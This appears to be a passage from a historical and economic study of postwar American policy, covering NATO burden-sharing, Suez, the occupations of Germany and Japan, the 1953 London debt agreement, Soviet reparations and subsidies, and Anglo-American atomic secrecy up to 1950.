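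They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose Big Atlantis is twice as large and values every army division twice as much, and that a division costs either country $1 billion a year.

| Division | Worth to Big Atlantis ($ billion) | Worth to Little Atlantis ($ billion) | Worth to both ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Third | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
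| Fourth | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Alone, each country buys divisions until the next one is worth less than it costs. Big Atlantis buys four and Little Atlantis buys three. If they form an alliance, they have seven, more than either would pay for, and both start cutting. Big Atlantis stops when the total reaches four. Little Atlantis values the fourth division at only $0.8 billion, so it keeps cutting until it has none. Big Atlantis then pays the whole $4 billion, and Little Atlantis gets a third of the benefit for free.

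Big Atlantis is no worse off than it was alone, since it would have bought four divisions anyway. But the alliance still has too few divisions. A fifth would cost $1 billion and be worth $1.2 billion to the two countries together, but neither will buy it alone because it is worth only $0.8 billion to Big Atlantis and $0.4 billion to Little Atlantis. If they agreed to split the cost of each extra division two to one, Big Atlantis would pay $0.67 billion for the fifth and Little Atlantis $0.33 billion, and both would gain.

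Real allies do not behave in quite so extreme a way. A government that already spends heavily on defence finds each further tax rise harder, which limits what the large country will do. Small countries also keep forces for their own purposes, as Portugal did to fight the independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predicted only that larger members would spend a larger share of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its output, Britain 7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. This result was statistically significant, but without the United States the correlation falls to about 0.36, which is not significant. Leaving out Portugal instead raises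 it to about 0.73.

Their better evidence concerns pipelines, depots and other shared facilities, whose costs the members split by fixed, negotiated percentages. By their figures, in 1960 the United States had about 63% of the fourteen members' income and accounted for about 74% of their military spending, but it paid only 37% of the shared costs. Smaller members paid more of these costs relative to their income than larger ones did. The theory predicts this when allies split the cost of every addition, although the host countries also got to keep the facilities.

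The study counted the whole American defence budget, including forces in Asia that did little for Belgium. Later economists allowed for this with the joint product model, described in Sandler (1993), a survey also titled *The Economic Theory of Alliances*. In this model, the same spending yields both shared protection and purely national benefits. Even so, the theory suggests that a dominant country can share protection at unusually low cost if it would have built most of the forces for its own use. Small allies also gain a bargaining advantage, since the United States could hardly threaten to abandon Denmark to the Soviet Union when losing Denmark would also hurt the United States. Members still argue about which of them spend too little.

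### What Washington received and what it kept

Connally told Acheson that if the treaty did not bring bases in Greenland and Iceland, the United States "would not be getting very much". Aircraft then had to refuel on the way to Europe, and officials called the countries that controlled the refueling sites the stepping-stones. Denmark signed an agreement on Greenland in 1951, and Portugal signed one on the Azores. Iceland, which had no army, had joined on the understanding that it would host no foreign troops in peacetime, but it let American forces in during the Korean War.

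The United States also got military command. Every supreme allied commander in Europe since Eisenhower has been an American, who commands the American forces there as well. The allies wanted this because an American general in charge made it more likely that American troops would fight. In return, the allies got a say in the North Atlantic Council, where members decide by consensus, so even Luxembourg can block a formal decision. Recipients of Marshall aid never had such a veto over the ECA.

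That veto did not cover nuclear weapons. In December 1950 NATO ministers approved defence plans that included using them if necessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO's First 50 Years*, but the United States owned the weapons and its president decided whether to use them. That same month Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington after Truman had spoken of possibly using the bomb in Korea. Truman told him privately that he would consult Britain first, but would not put it in writing. From the late 1950s several allies had missiles or aircraft that could carry American warheads, but American soldiers kept custody of the warheads. In the 1960s Washington proposed a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, and the fleet was never created. American law also banned sharing most atomic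 information.

Through the nuclear guarantee, the United States therefore shared benefits with its allies but very little power. The guarantee protected them for as long as the American president chose to honour it, and they could not use the weapons without his approval. Charles de Gaulle, who doubted that any president would risk American cities for European ones, built a French bomb. In 1966 he took France out of the integrated command and told American forces to leave the country, which they did.

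### Empire by invitation

The best-known name for this relationship comes from *Empire by Invitation?*, a 1986 paper by the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad. He argued that American power in Western Europe after 1945 amounted to an empire, but one that European governments had asked for. Bevin's diplomacy, the requests for arms and the appeal for Eisenhower all support his argument. Lundestad did not think the invitations caused American policy, since Washington had its own reasons for accepting them.

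Lundestad's argument works less well where Washington wanted something its allies did not. France had not invited German rearmament, and Iceland's government joined the alliance while protesters rioted outside its parliament. The invitations came from governments, and many French and Italian voters supported Communist parties that opposed the invitations. Yet the outcomes often support his argument. When France defied Dulles in 1954, he did not carry out his threatened reappraisal of American policy, and West Germany rearmed on terms that France had helped to write. Dobson and Marsh describe Western Europe after 1950 as a difficult theatre for American policy-makers, who could not topple inconvenient leaders there or use economic aid to decide outcomes. An ally could usually refuse an American request without serious consequences, but acting against American wishes was more dangerous, as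 Britain found at Suez in 1956.

### Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which Britain and France were the main shareholders. That autumn Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt and then invaded, claiming that they were there to separate the Israeli and Egyptian forces. They did not tell President Eisenhower. Article 5 gave them no claim on American help, because Egypt lay outside the treaty area and they were the attackers.

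Eisenhower opposed them at the United Nations and, more effectively, by putting financial pressure on Britain. Investors were selling pounds, and the Bank of England had to spend its dollars to hold the exchange rate. Britain needed to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had by far the most votes, and Washington withheld its support until the British agreed to leave. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and announced its withdrawal on 3 December. A week later the Fund made $1.3 billion available.

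Eisenhower resented the deception, which came in the last days of his re-election campaign. He also feared that the invasion would push Arab governments towards Moscow and distract attention from the Soviet troops who were crushing a revolt in Hungary. Washington had lent, given and promised so much to Britain and France because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and it now punished them partly for the same reason. American troops stayed in Europe throughout the crisis, and the treaty remained in force.

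## Occupied countries under American and Soviet control

Britain and France could refuse some American requests because Washington wanted their cooperation, but Germany and Japan could refuse almost nothing after they surrendered in 1945. The United States at first planned to keep both defeated countries weak, yet within three years it was paying for their recovery. Over the same years the Soviet Union shipped factories home from its zone of Germany and took coal and machinery from the rest of Eastern Europe.

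### The plans to keep Germany weak

In September 1944 the American Treasury, under Henry Morgenthau, drew up a plan for a defeated Germany, which appears in Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944). Poland and France would take territory, most of the rest would become two states, and an international body would run the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel. Instead of yearly payments, the countries Germany had invaded would receive German factories and the forced labour of German workers. The occupying army would take no responsibility for prices, rationing, housing or transport. When Harry Dexter White presented the plan to other departments, he went further and insisted that the Ruhr should not trade with the rest of Germany.

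The State Department also wanted to hold Germans to a subsistence standard of living. But it saw no direct American interest in reparations, and so no reason to build up German industry to collect them. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected to the whole approach. Before the war, he wrote, ten European countries had bought more from Germany than from anyone else, and Europe could not recover quickly with the Ruhr turned into a "ghost territory". He also thought that keeping a whole people on the edge of poverty would tend to "breed war". He used the trading and security motives to argue for German recovery while the Soviet Union was still an ally, and he listed Russia among the countries that had relied on German goods.

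President Roosevelt sided with Morgenthau at first. He wrote to his secretary of state from Quebec on 15 September, approving "the general idea of not rehabilitating the Ruhr, Saar, etc." (*Québec Conference 1944 (OCTAGON)*). He backed away within weeks, after the plan reached the newspapers. Some of it survived in JCS 1067, the orders for the American zone (*Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces*, 1945, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images). The commander could take no steps "looking toward the economic rehabilitation of Germany", and he had to keep living standards there no higher than in any neighbouring Allied country. He could still do whatever was necessary to prevent starvation, or disease and unrest that would endanger his troops, and this exception turned out to be expensive.

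### Paying to feed Germany

American officials had some warning from the 1920s, when Germany borrowed heavily abroad while it was supposed to be paying reparations, and later defaulted. Much of the money had come from Americans. In the State Department's *Proposed Directive to U.S., U.S.S.R. and U. K. Commanders-in-Chief*, a working paper for the Potsdam conference of July 1945, the American delegation wanted Germany to develop exports that would pay for reparations, urgent relief and its own minimum imports.

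The occupiers restricted German industry and ran the four zones separately, so Germany could not earn enough to pay for its food, and American and British taxpayers paid for it instead. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane writes in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung* (2004), a paper on Germany's debts, that the western Allies soon saw the absurdity of taking reparations from people they were trying to feed.

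In May 1946 Lucius Clay, the deputy military governor, stopped sending dismantled plant from the American zone to other powers because he wanted to make France and the Soviet Union agree to run Germany as one economy. Britain could not afford its own zone and merged it with the American one on 1 January 1947. That March former president Herbert Hoover, whom Truman had sent to study the problem, recommended freeing German industry to export. In the title of his report, he gave relief for American taxpayers as a reason.

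Washington replaced JCS 1067 in July 1947, four months after the Truman Doctrine and a month after Marshall's speech at Harvard. Under the new orders, Clay was to help Germans reach a higher standard of living and economic self-sufficiency, according to a newspaper report from Berlin, *America Has New Plan for Germany's Recovery* (Papers Past). Dismantling continued on a smaller scale, partly because other countries still had claims. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, agreed in testimony on the Marshall Plan that the German economy did not need the surplus plant and that its removal met the legitimate claims of the western allies (George C. Marshall Foundation, 2014).

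The next obstacle to recovery was an excess of money. The Nazi government had printed far more than there were goods to buy at controlled prices, so shopkeepers hid their stock and people paid in cigarettes. On 20 June 1948 the western powers replaced the old currency with the Deutsche Mark. They converted savings at about 6.5 new marks per 100 old ones but kept wages at the same number of marks. Goods reappeared in shop windows almost at once. German savers bore the cost, while owners of factories and houses kept most of their wealth.

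In 1946 American economists drafted a currency reform for all four occupation zones, and negotiations with the Soviets over it dragged on until early 1948. When the western powers brought the new marks into West Berlin, the Soviet Union blockaded the city. In this case the effort to make Germany self-supporting was a response to the rivalry with Moscow and also intensified it.

### The London debt agreement of 1953

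West Germany still owed money for the Marshall Plan and other postwar relief, and on bonds that German governments, cities and firms had sold abroad between the wars. Nobody would lend it much more until it settled these debts. The Allies had also made a settlement a condition of ending the occupation. Guinnane counts about 13.5 billion marks of pre-war debt, 2.6 billion of unpaid interest and 16.2 billion of postwar debt. In February 1953, creditors and debtors signed an agreement in London under which Germans would repay about 14.5 billion marks.

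The true reduction was larger. At a simple rate of 3% a year, the unpaid interest would have come to nearly 7.7 billion marks. Many of the old bonds also contained gold clauses, which promised repayment in dollars worth as much gold as those the investor had lent. The United States had since devalued the dollar, so each dollar of such a bond should have cost Germany 7.11 marks. The negotiators ignored the clauses and let Germany pay 4.20, so these bondholders lost about 40% of what they had been promised.

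The American government cut its claim on West Germany for postwar debt from $3.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The $1.7 billion it gave up was more than West Germany's whole share of Marshall aid. American negotiators had at first proposed to forgive all the postwar debt, but Britain, which was much poorer than the United States, would not go that far. The American offer depended on a settlement with private bondholders, and the reduction left West Germany with more money to pay them. The American senator Guy Gillette complained that taxpayers were losing money so that private creditors could collect.

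Guinnane gives two reasons for the generosity. Tension with Moscow had turned a defeated enemy into a valued ally, and the rest of Europe could not prosper without a healthy German economy, as Stimson had argued in 1944. Guinnane adds that few heavily indebted poor countries today have either advantage.

Historians disagree about whether the 1953 London Debt Agreement limited West Germany's yearly payments to a share of its export earnings. *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2019) describes such a limit. According to Guinnane, the Allies refused a firm escape clause because they feared that a German government might deliberately reduce its exports, and West Germany got only the right to ask for talks if it ran into trouble. It never needed those talks. Interest in 1953 came to 567 million marks, against a trade surplus of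 708 million, and the surplus grew quickly afterwards.

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also estimate what the West German government would have spent without the relief, using a weighted combination of other countries as a comparison. They find that spending would have been lower, and that social spending in particular rose after the agreement. The method cannot easily separate the effect of debt relief from other things that were going well in West Germany at the time. The economy had been growing fast since 1948, so the agreement may have helped sustain the recovery but cannot have started it.

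### Japan

Japan followed a similar course about a year behind. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander there, imposed a new constitution, had landlords' fields sold to their tenants, legalised unions and began to break up the family-owned business groups that dominated industry. Like his counterpart in Germany, he was ordered to take no responsibility for economic recovery. Edwin Pauley, Truman's adviser on reparations, recommended taking a large part of Japan's heavy industry and giving it to the Asian countries Japan had invaded.

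By 1948 the United States was spending about $400 million a year on food and other supplies for Japan. Royall, whose department ran the occupation, argued in a speech that January that Americans could not keep paying indefinitely, and that a self-sufficient Japan would help deter another totalitarian threat. In April the Army asked for a further $180 million for the period to June 1949. The National Advisory Council's *Appropriation request for Economic Rehabilitation of Japan* (1948) shows that $125.6 million of it was for industrial raw materials, which Japanese factories would turn into goods, some for export.

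The National Security Council followed six months later with a new policy, NSC 13/2. Kennan had visited Japan in the spring, and the National Diet Library's *Recommendations with Respect to U.S. Policy toward Japan* (1948) traces the policy to his report. The United States would keep long-term control of Okinawa, expand its naval base at Yokosuka, strengthen the Japanese police, readmit politicians and businessmen it had barred from public life, and offer a peace treaty without punitive terms. Truman approved the policy on 9 October, according to the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Executive Secretary* (1948). In December Washington ordered MacArthur to make the Japanese government balance its budget, restrict credit, collect more tax and export as much as possible. The journal article *Far Eastern Commission* summarises this programme.

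Other Asian countries lost out from the change. The Far Eastern Commission, made up of Japan's former enemies, was supposed to set occupation policy. The Australian ambassador reported in *Makin to Department of External Affairs* that Washington wanted objections from other Far Eastern countries to interfere as little as possible with making Japan self-supporting. In 1949 the United States stopped removing Japanese plant for reparations, after deliveries worth only tens of millions of dollars. Japan therefore kept most of the machinery that China, the Philippines and other countries had expected to receive.

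### Rivalry or cost

The main changes can be set beside the two pressures that might explain them:

| Date | Change in American policy | Relations with Moscow | Cost to American taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 1945 | JCS 1067 rules out German recovery | Allies | Occupation just beginning |
| May 1946 | Clay stops sending plant abroad | Quarrels over Germany, no containment policy yet | Paying to feed the American zone |
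| January 1947 | British and American zones merge | Worsening | Britain cannot pay its share for long |
| July 1947 | New directive favours German recovery | Truman Doctrine announced in March | Rising towards $1 billion a year for Germany |
| April 1948 | Army asks for $180 million for Japan | Prague coup in February | About $400 million a year for Japan |
| October 1948 | NSC 13/2 sets recovery policy for Japan | Berlin blockade | Still high |
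| February 1953 | London debt agreement | War in Korea | West Germany running a trade surplus |

Cost explains the first moves better than fear of Soviet gains does. Clay and Hoover were trying to stop a drain on American money, and in Japan the department that paid for the occupation asked for recovery before the National Security Council adopted it as strategy. The argument that Europe needed German industry is older than either. But the cost of relief could also have led Americans to send less food or go home, and many in Congress would have been glad to do both. Fear of what Moscow would gain made those options look dangerous. By mid-1947 both pressures were strong, and officials used whichever argument suited their audience, so the two are hard to separate for that year.

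The debt agreement is the clearest evidence that rivalry with the Soviet Union influenced American policy. By 1953 West Germany was supporting itself, and collecting the whole $3.2 billion would have saved American taxpayers money, but the United States gave up more than half of it. Concern about cost started the change from punishment to recovery, and rivalry made the terms generous.

### What the Soviet Union took

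The Soviet Union came out of the war with a much stronger claim to compensation than the United States. History Skills' *Why did the Soviet Union reject Marshall Aid?* gives the usual count of about 1,700 towns and 70,000 villages destroyed, and historians commonly put Soviet deaths at around 27 million. At Yalta in February 1945 Stalin asked that Germany pay $20 billion, with half going to the Soviet Union. Katasonov, in *Reparations from the Second World War*, an article sympathetic to Stalin, puts the Soviet share of the damage to the Allies at about half. The Western powers never agreed to a total, so Moscow took most of what it wanted from its own zone. It used four main methods:

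- Dismantled plant. Soviet teams removed factories and even the second track from railway lines. By common estimates East Germany lost about a third of its industrial capacity, though much of the machinery rusted in transit or never worked again.
- Reparations from current output. East German factories delivered part of what they made for years, from ships to railway wagons. Hungary and Romania, which had fought on Germany's side, each owed $300 million in goods, most or all of it to the Soviet Union.
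- Joint companies. In Romania and elsewhere the Soviet Union took half-shares in oil, transport and other firms, often by contributing property it had seized from Germans. In East Germany it owned some 200 of the largest works outright.
- Low-priced coal. Under an agreement of 1945 Poland sold the Soviet Union millions of tons a year at a little over a dollar a ton, perhaps a tenth of what Scandinavian buyers paid.

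Paul Marer, an American economist who studied Soviet trade, estimated that Eastern Europe transferred about $14 billion to the Soviet Union during the first postwar decade, most of it from East Germany. The Marshall Plan gave Western Europe a similar amount, $13.3 billion. Because the Marshall countries had about three times as many people, they gained roughly $50 per person, while Eastern Europe lost roughly $150 per person.

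Marer's figure is only a rough guide. A productive machine tool might be worth only its scrap value after a winter on a railway siding, so East Germany lost more than the Soviet Union gained. The total also depends on how one converts marks into dollars, which year's prices one uses, and whether one counts uranium from East German mines and the cost of keeping Soviet troops. The estimate could be wrong by several billion dollars, but resources would still have flowed from East Germany to the Soviet Union.

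The United States also took things from Germany. American and British teams copied the patents, designs and research files of German firms and recruited German scientists. Soviet officials claimed this material was worth about $10 billion, a figure the historian John Gimbel thought was not far-fetched. Its value is even harder to estimate than that of dismantled plant. Germans could still use the copied knowledge, whereas they lost the factories that were shipped to Russia.

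The Soviet Union reduced its demands after East German workers rebelled in June 1953. It ended reparations from the start of 1954 and returned nearly all the East German companies it had taken over. In 1956, after unrest in Poland, it cancelled Polish debts to make up for the coal it had bought from Poland at low prices.

### Did Moscow later subsidise its satellites?

Some economists believed that by the 1970s the flow had reversed and the Soviet Union was subsidizing its allies. It mostly sold them oil, gas and raw materials and bought machinery and consumer goods from them. In 1983 Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous estimated how much more it would have gained by selling its oil and buying its machinery on world markets, and they called the difference an implicit subsidy. They put it at $5 billion to $6 billion a year for 1974 to 1978. They thought Moscow was getting something in return. *Soviet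 Subsidies to Eastern Economies*, which makes the same case from Polish trade statistics for 1980, describes the return as military, political and ideological benefits from the ruling communist parties.

Part of the subsidy came from a pricing rule the bloc used from the mid-1970s, which based its oil price on the average world price over the previous five years. If oil cost $3 a barrel for four years and then jumped to $12, the average would be only $4.80, and buyers would not pay the full $12 until the higher price had lasted for five years. The rule worked against buyers when prices fell, and after the oil price collapsed in 1986, Eastern Europe was paying more than the world price.

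CIA analysts described the 1970s less generously. In their account, Moscow changed its pricing rule to profit from rising oil prices, and Eastern Europe had to export more and more goods to pay for its oil. But the Soviet Union still did not press its full advantage, since it kept the oil price well below the world level, let its allies run up trade deficits and went on accepting poor-quality goods.

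The estimated subsidy depends heavily on how much the machinery was worth. Suppose the Soviet Union sent Poland oil worth $100 million on the world market in exchange for machinery that would have sold in the West for $50 million. If the machinery was worth only that much, the subsidy was $50 million. If it was worth $80 million, and would have sold for less in the West because Polish firms had no dealers or reputation there, the subsidy was $20 million. Marrese and Vaňous assumed large discounts for poor quality, which critics thought were too large.

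Other economists accepted that the prices were unusual but disputed the motive. Brada (1985), in *Soviet subsidization of Eastern Europe*, and Franklyn Holzman looked for economic explanations, mainly the effects of a customs union. Countries that trade mostly behind a common barrier pay one another prices that differ from world prices. Members of the European Community, for example, bought one another's food at well above the world price. If this explained Soviet prices, the Eastern European countries should also have charged one another low prices for raw materials and high prices for machinery. If they used world prices among themselves, the subsidy looks more like a Soviet choice.

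Marrese and Vaňous found that Romania received almost no Soviet subsidy, while Bulgaria received nearly $58 a person each year. Romania had the most independent foreign policy in the bloc, which fits the idea that the subsidies were payment for loyalty. But it also had its own oil and bought little from the Soviet Union, so it could hardly have received much of an oil subsidy.

Eastern European output fell sharply after 1990, when trade with the Soviet Union collapsed and moved to world prices. Dani Rodrik, in *Making Sense of the Soviet Trade Shock in Eastern Europe*, attributes the whole fall in Hungary to the loss of this trade, including the loss of import subsidies. Aslund (2000), in *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism*, also counts the end of implicit subsidies among the causes of the fall in measured output. These studies support the claim that Eastern Europe had been getting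 better terms than the world market offered, but they do not show whether Moscow meant to buy loyalty.

### Wealth, war damage and the type of government

Differences in wealth and war damage explain much of the contrast in the 1940s. The United States had suffered little damage at home and did not need German machines, as the State Department had recognised in 1944. The Soviet Union was poorer than East Germany and needed almost everything. France was a democracy, but it had suffered under occupation, and Guinnane notes that it too took enough from its zone to hold back recovery there, although less than the Soviet Union did.

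War damage cannot explain the price Moscow paid for Polish coal. Poland had been on the Allied side and had lost a larger share of its people than the Soviet Union, so Moscow had no claim to compensation from it. Stalin could set the price because the Polish government depended on him. Western European governments, by contrast, answered to voters who might choose communists, so Truman had to consider what those voters would accept. The type of government mattered on both sides of the bargain. A democracy could also be harsh when it occupied a country with no voice, as the American directive JCS 1067 showed in Germany, and the Americans softened that policy well before Germans could elect a national government.

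If the later subsidies were deliberate, they are harder to explain by wealth or regime. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was still a dictatorship and still poorer per head than East Germany or Czechoslovakia. But it had far more oil, which made cheap sales easier to afford. It had also sent tanks into East Berlin in 1953, Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968, and had learned that it could not take its allies' obedience for granted.

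## The atomic monopoly that was not shared

The United States gave its allies money, markets and protection in the late 1940s, but it refused to share the atomic bomb, the technology in which its lead was greatest. Britain had helped build the bomb and had written American promises of continued cooperation, but by the summer of 1946 the United States had ended most of the exchange of atomic information. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs of its own.

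### Two promises to Britain

British scientists reported in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. In Johnson's *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1990), a former State Department adviser on atomic energy recalled that the American effort had floundered until the British report arrived. Britain could not spare the labour and materials for the huge plants a bomb required, so it sent at least two dozen of its best scientists to join the American project. The Americans kept them out of the laboratory and factory that made plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb.

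President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, set the terms of this collaboration in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943):

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to a third country without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war, because the United States was bearing most of the cost.
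- Scientists working on the same problems would exchange ideas freely, but the two governments would decide case by case what to share about the design and running of large plants.

Britain wanted a veto over the bomb's use partly because Germany might have answered an American atomic attack by striking London. The veto gave Britain more power over American weapons than any NATO ally later received. The British used it only to agree, on 4 July 1945, that the United States could bomb Japan.

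The Quebec Agreement dealt mainly with finishing the bomb during the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Churchill obtained a broader promise that the two countries would continue "full collaboration" on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both agreed to stop. He later enclosed the text in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Roosevelt died the following April, and the American officials responsible for the project could not find an authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it. According to one story, a naval officer at the White House had seen the project's British code name, "tube alloys", and filed the paper with documents about torpedo tubes.

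In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Talks on a detailed agreement broke down the following April, as Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. UN members had to register new treaties with the organization, so a private deal with Britain would have become public while Washington was proposing international control. Britain had also announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and American officials did not want them in a country so exposed to attack.

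Attlee told Truman that Britain had given up its own project during the war and was now entitled to help. He complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but not on sharing information, which would benefit the British. Truman replied that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science. Nobody had told him that it included plans for a plutonium reactor. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading scientific adviser, also saw no reason to help Britain build a competing atomic industry. The administration therefore refused Britain what it wanted most before Congress had passed any law on the subject.

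### Why Congress passed the McMahon Act

Senator Brien McMahon introduced his atomic energy bill in December 1945. He wanted civilians, not the army, to control the new technology, and early versions allowed basic scientific information to circulate freely. In February 1946 news broke that a Soviet embassy clerk had exposed a spy ring in Canada. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told McMahon's committee that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information to Soviet agents. The senators then replaced the section "Dissemination of Information" with one titled "Control of Information". The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote, the House approved it by 265 to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

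The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against atomic weapons existed. It also created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covered making weapons, producing their fuel and using that fuel for power. Anyone who disclosed such data to give a foreign country an advantage could go to prison for twenty years, or be executed if they also meant to injure the United States. The law made no exception for allies. A treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement approved by Congress could override any of these rules, but the president could no longer share atomic secrets on his own authority.

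Very few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement, but this seems doubtful. When Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, described the agreement to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 12 May 1947, several members walked out, furious that the United States needed another country's permission to use its own weapon. If they had known a year earlier, they might have delayed the bill, but they might also have made it harsher.

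Resentment of the president's secrecy had been building for some time. Senators Connally and Vandenberg learned of the November 1945 declaration with Attlee and King only when Truman read it out, and they refused to stay for the photographs. Congress had good reason to fear spies, but it was also taking back control of a programme it had paid for without knowing what it was.

### The offer to Moscow

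Some of the officials who knew most about the bomb thought secrecy would not protect the American lead for long. Before the war ended, Bush and the chemist James Conant told Stimson that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. According to OSTI, the US government's energy science information office, they proposed freely exchanging scientific knowledge under an international body whose inspectors could enter any laboratory or factory in the world. In September 1945 Stimson urged Truman's Cabinet to approach Moscow. Most of the Cabinet opposed him, though Acheson supported him.

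The first detailed American plan came from a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published it as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They saw that inspection alone would not work, because a reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, so an inspector who found a national reactor would have to prove that its owner meant to build bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving governments and companies the safe uses. Any country that ran its own plutonium plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that none could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its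 soil.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed roughly this order:

1. Governments would sign a treaty creating the authority, which would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.
2. The authority would take control of the mines and dangerous plants in stages, and the United States would release information as each stage required it.
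3. Once the controls and the penalties for breaking them were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to make them.

Baruch also added that no country could use its veto in the Security Council to protect itself from punishment for a violation.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with the opposite order. He proposed that governments ban the bomb, destroy every stock within three months of a treaty taking effect, and work out enforcement afterwards. The disagreement was hard to resolve because each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after dismantling them, the Americans would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States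 would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly making some.

Baruch's rule on the veto made matters worse for Moscow, because in 1946 the United States could count on a majority in most United Nations bodies. Without the veto, the Soviet Union would have had little protection against penalties imposed by governments friendly to Washington. According to the United Nations (1946) record for 27 December, the Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft report. Three days later the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor on Christmas Day. Talks continued into 1948 without result.

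Stalin would probably have rejected any terms, since he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. But Washington also risked little by making its offer. If the scheme collapsed before the last stage, the United States would still have had its bombs and its lead. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. Unlike in its other postwar programmes, Washington was offering to share power with a rival, but only after the rival had lost the means to compete.

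### Uranium and Marshall aid

The McMahon Act limited the atomic information the United States could share, but American officials still wanted foreign uranium. The United States, Britain and Canada bought ore jointly, much of it from the Belgian Congo. Under a July 1946 arrangement, the Americans and British divided new supplies equally. Britain, which had no large reactors yet, accumulated about 3,250 tons while American bomb factories were running short.

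In November 1947 Vandenberg, who was about to lead the Marshall Plan through the Senate, and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper discussed this with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, and James Forrestal, the secretary of defense. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Vandenberg would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett did not secure the uranium and an end to the Quebec veto. Lovett hurried the negotiations to keep the subject out of the debate on the plan, as he explained to Marshall in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*.

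The British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship any of their uranium stockpile. By January 1948 they had agreed to let the United States take the Congo's entire uranium output for two years and to reduce their stocks to what they needed for current work. They also gave up their veto over American use of the bomb. In return, the United States gave up its right to set the terms of Britain's commercial use of atomic energy and agreed to exchange information in nine areas. Lovett told the Joint Committee, "We stand to learn more than we give" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

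The governments recorded the deal in committee minutes and called it a *modus vivendi*, a temporary working arrangement, which did not need a Senate vote. Lovett credited the result to a frank argument that no Western country could feel secure if American bomb production slowed. Britain also badly needed Marshall aid that winter. The surviving papers do not show whether the British knew of Vandenberg's threat, but he had been ready to use Marshall aid to obtain uranium from Britain, its largest recipient.

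Even the limited exchange of information was difficult. Cyril Smith, an American metallurgist, went to Britain in 1948 with permission to discuss plutonium, one of the nine agreed subjects. McMahon, Hickenlooper and Bush were enraged when they found out. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American programme, called off the talks while he was still in Britain.

### The Soviet test and the British bomb

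The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Bush and Conant's estimate had been about right, while Groves had expected the monopoly to last as long as twenty years. Soviet spies had shortened the work, perhaps by a year or two. The most useful was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to the American laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team. He passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, so the McMahon Act came too late to stop him.

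The Soviet test made Britain more valuable as an ally, and in the autumn of 1949 the American and British governments came close to an agreement that would have restored much of their wartime cooperation. Then Fuchs confessed, and British police arrested him in February 1950. Congress had demanded in the summer of 1949 that no weapons information go to allies without its approval, and the arrest ended any chance of that approval.

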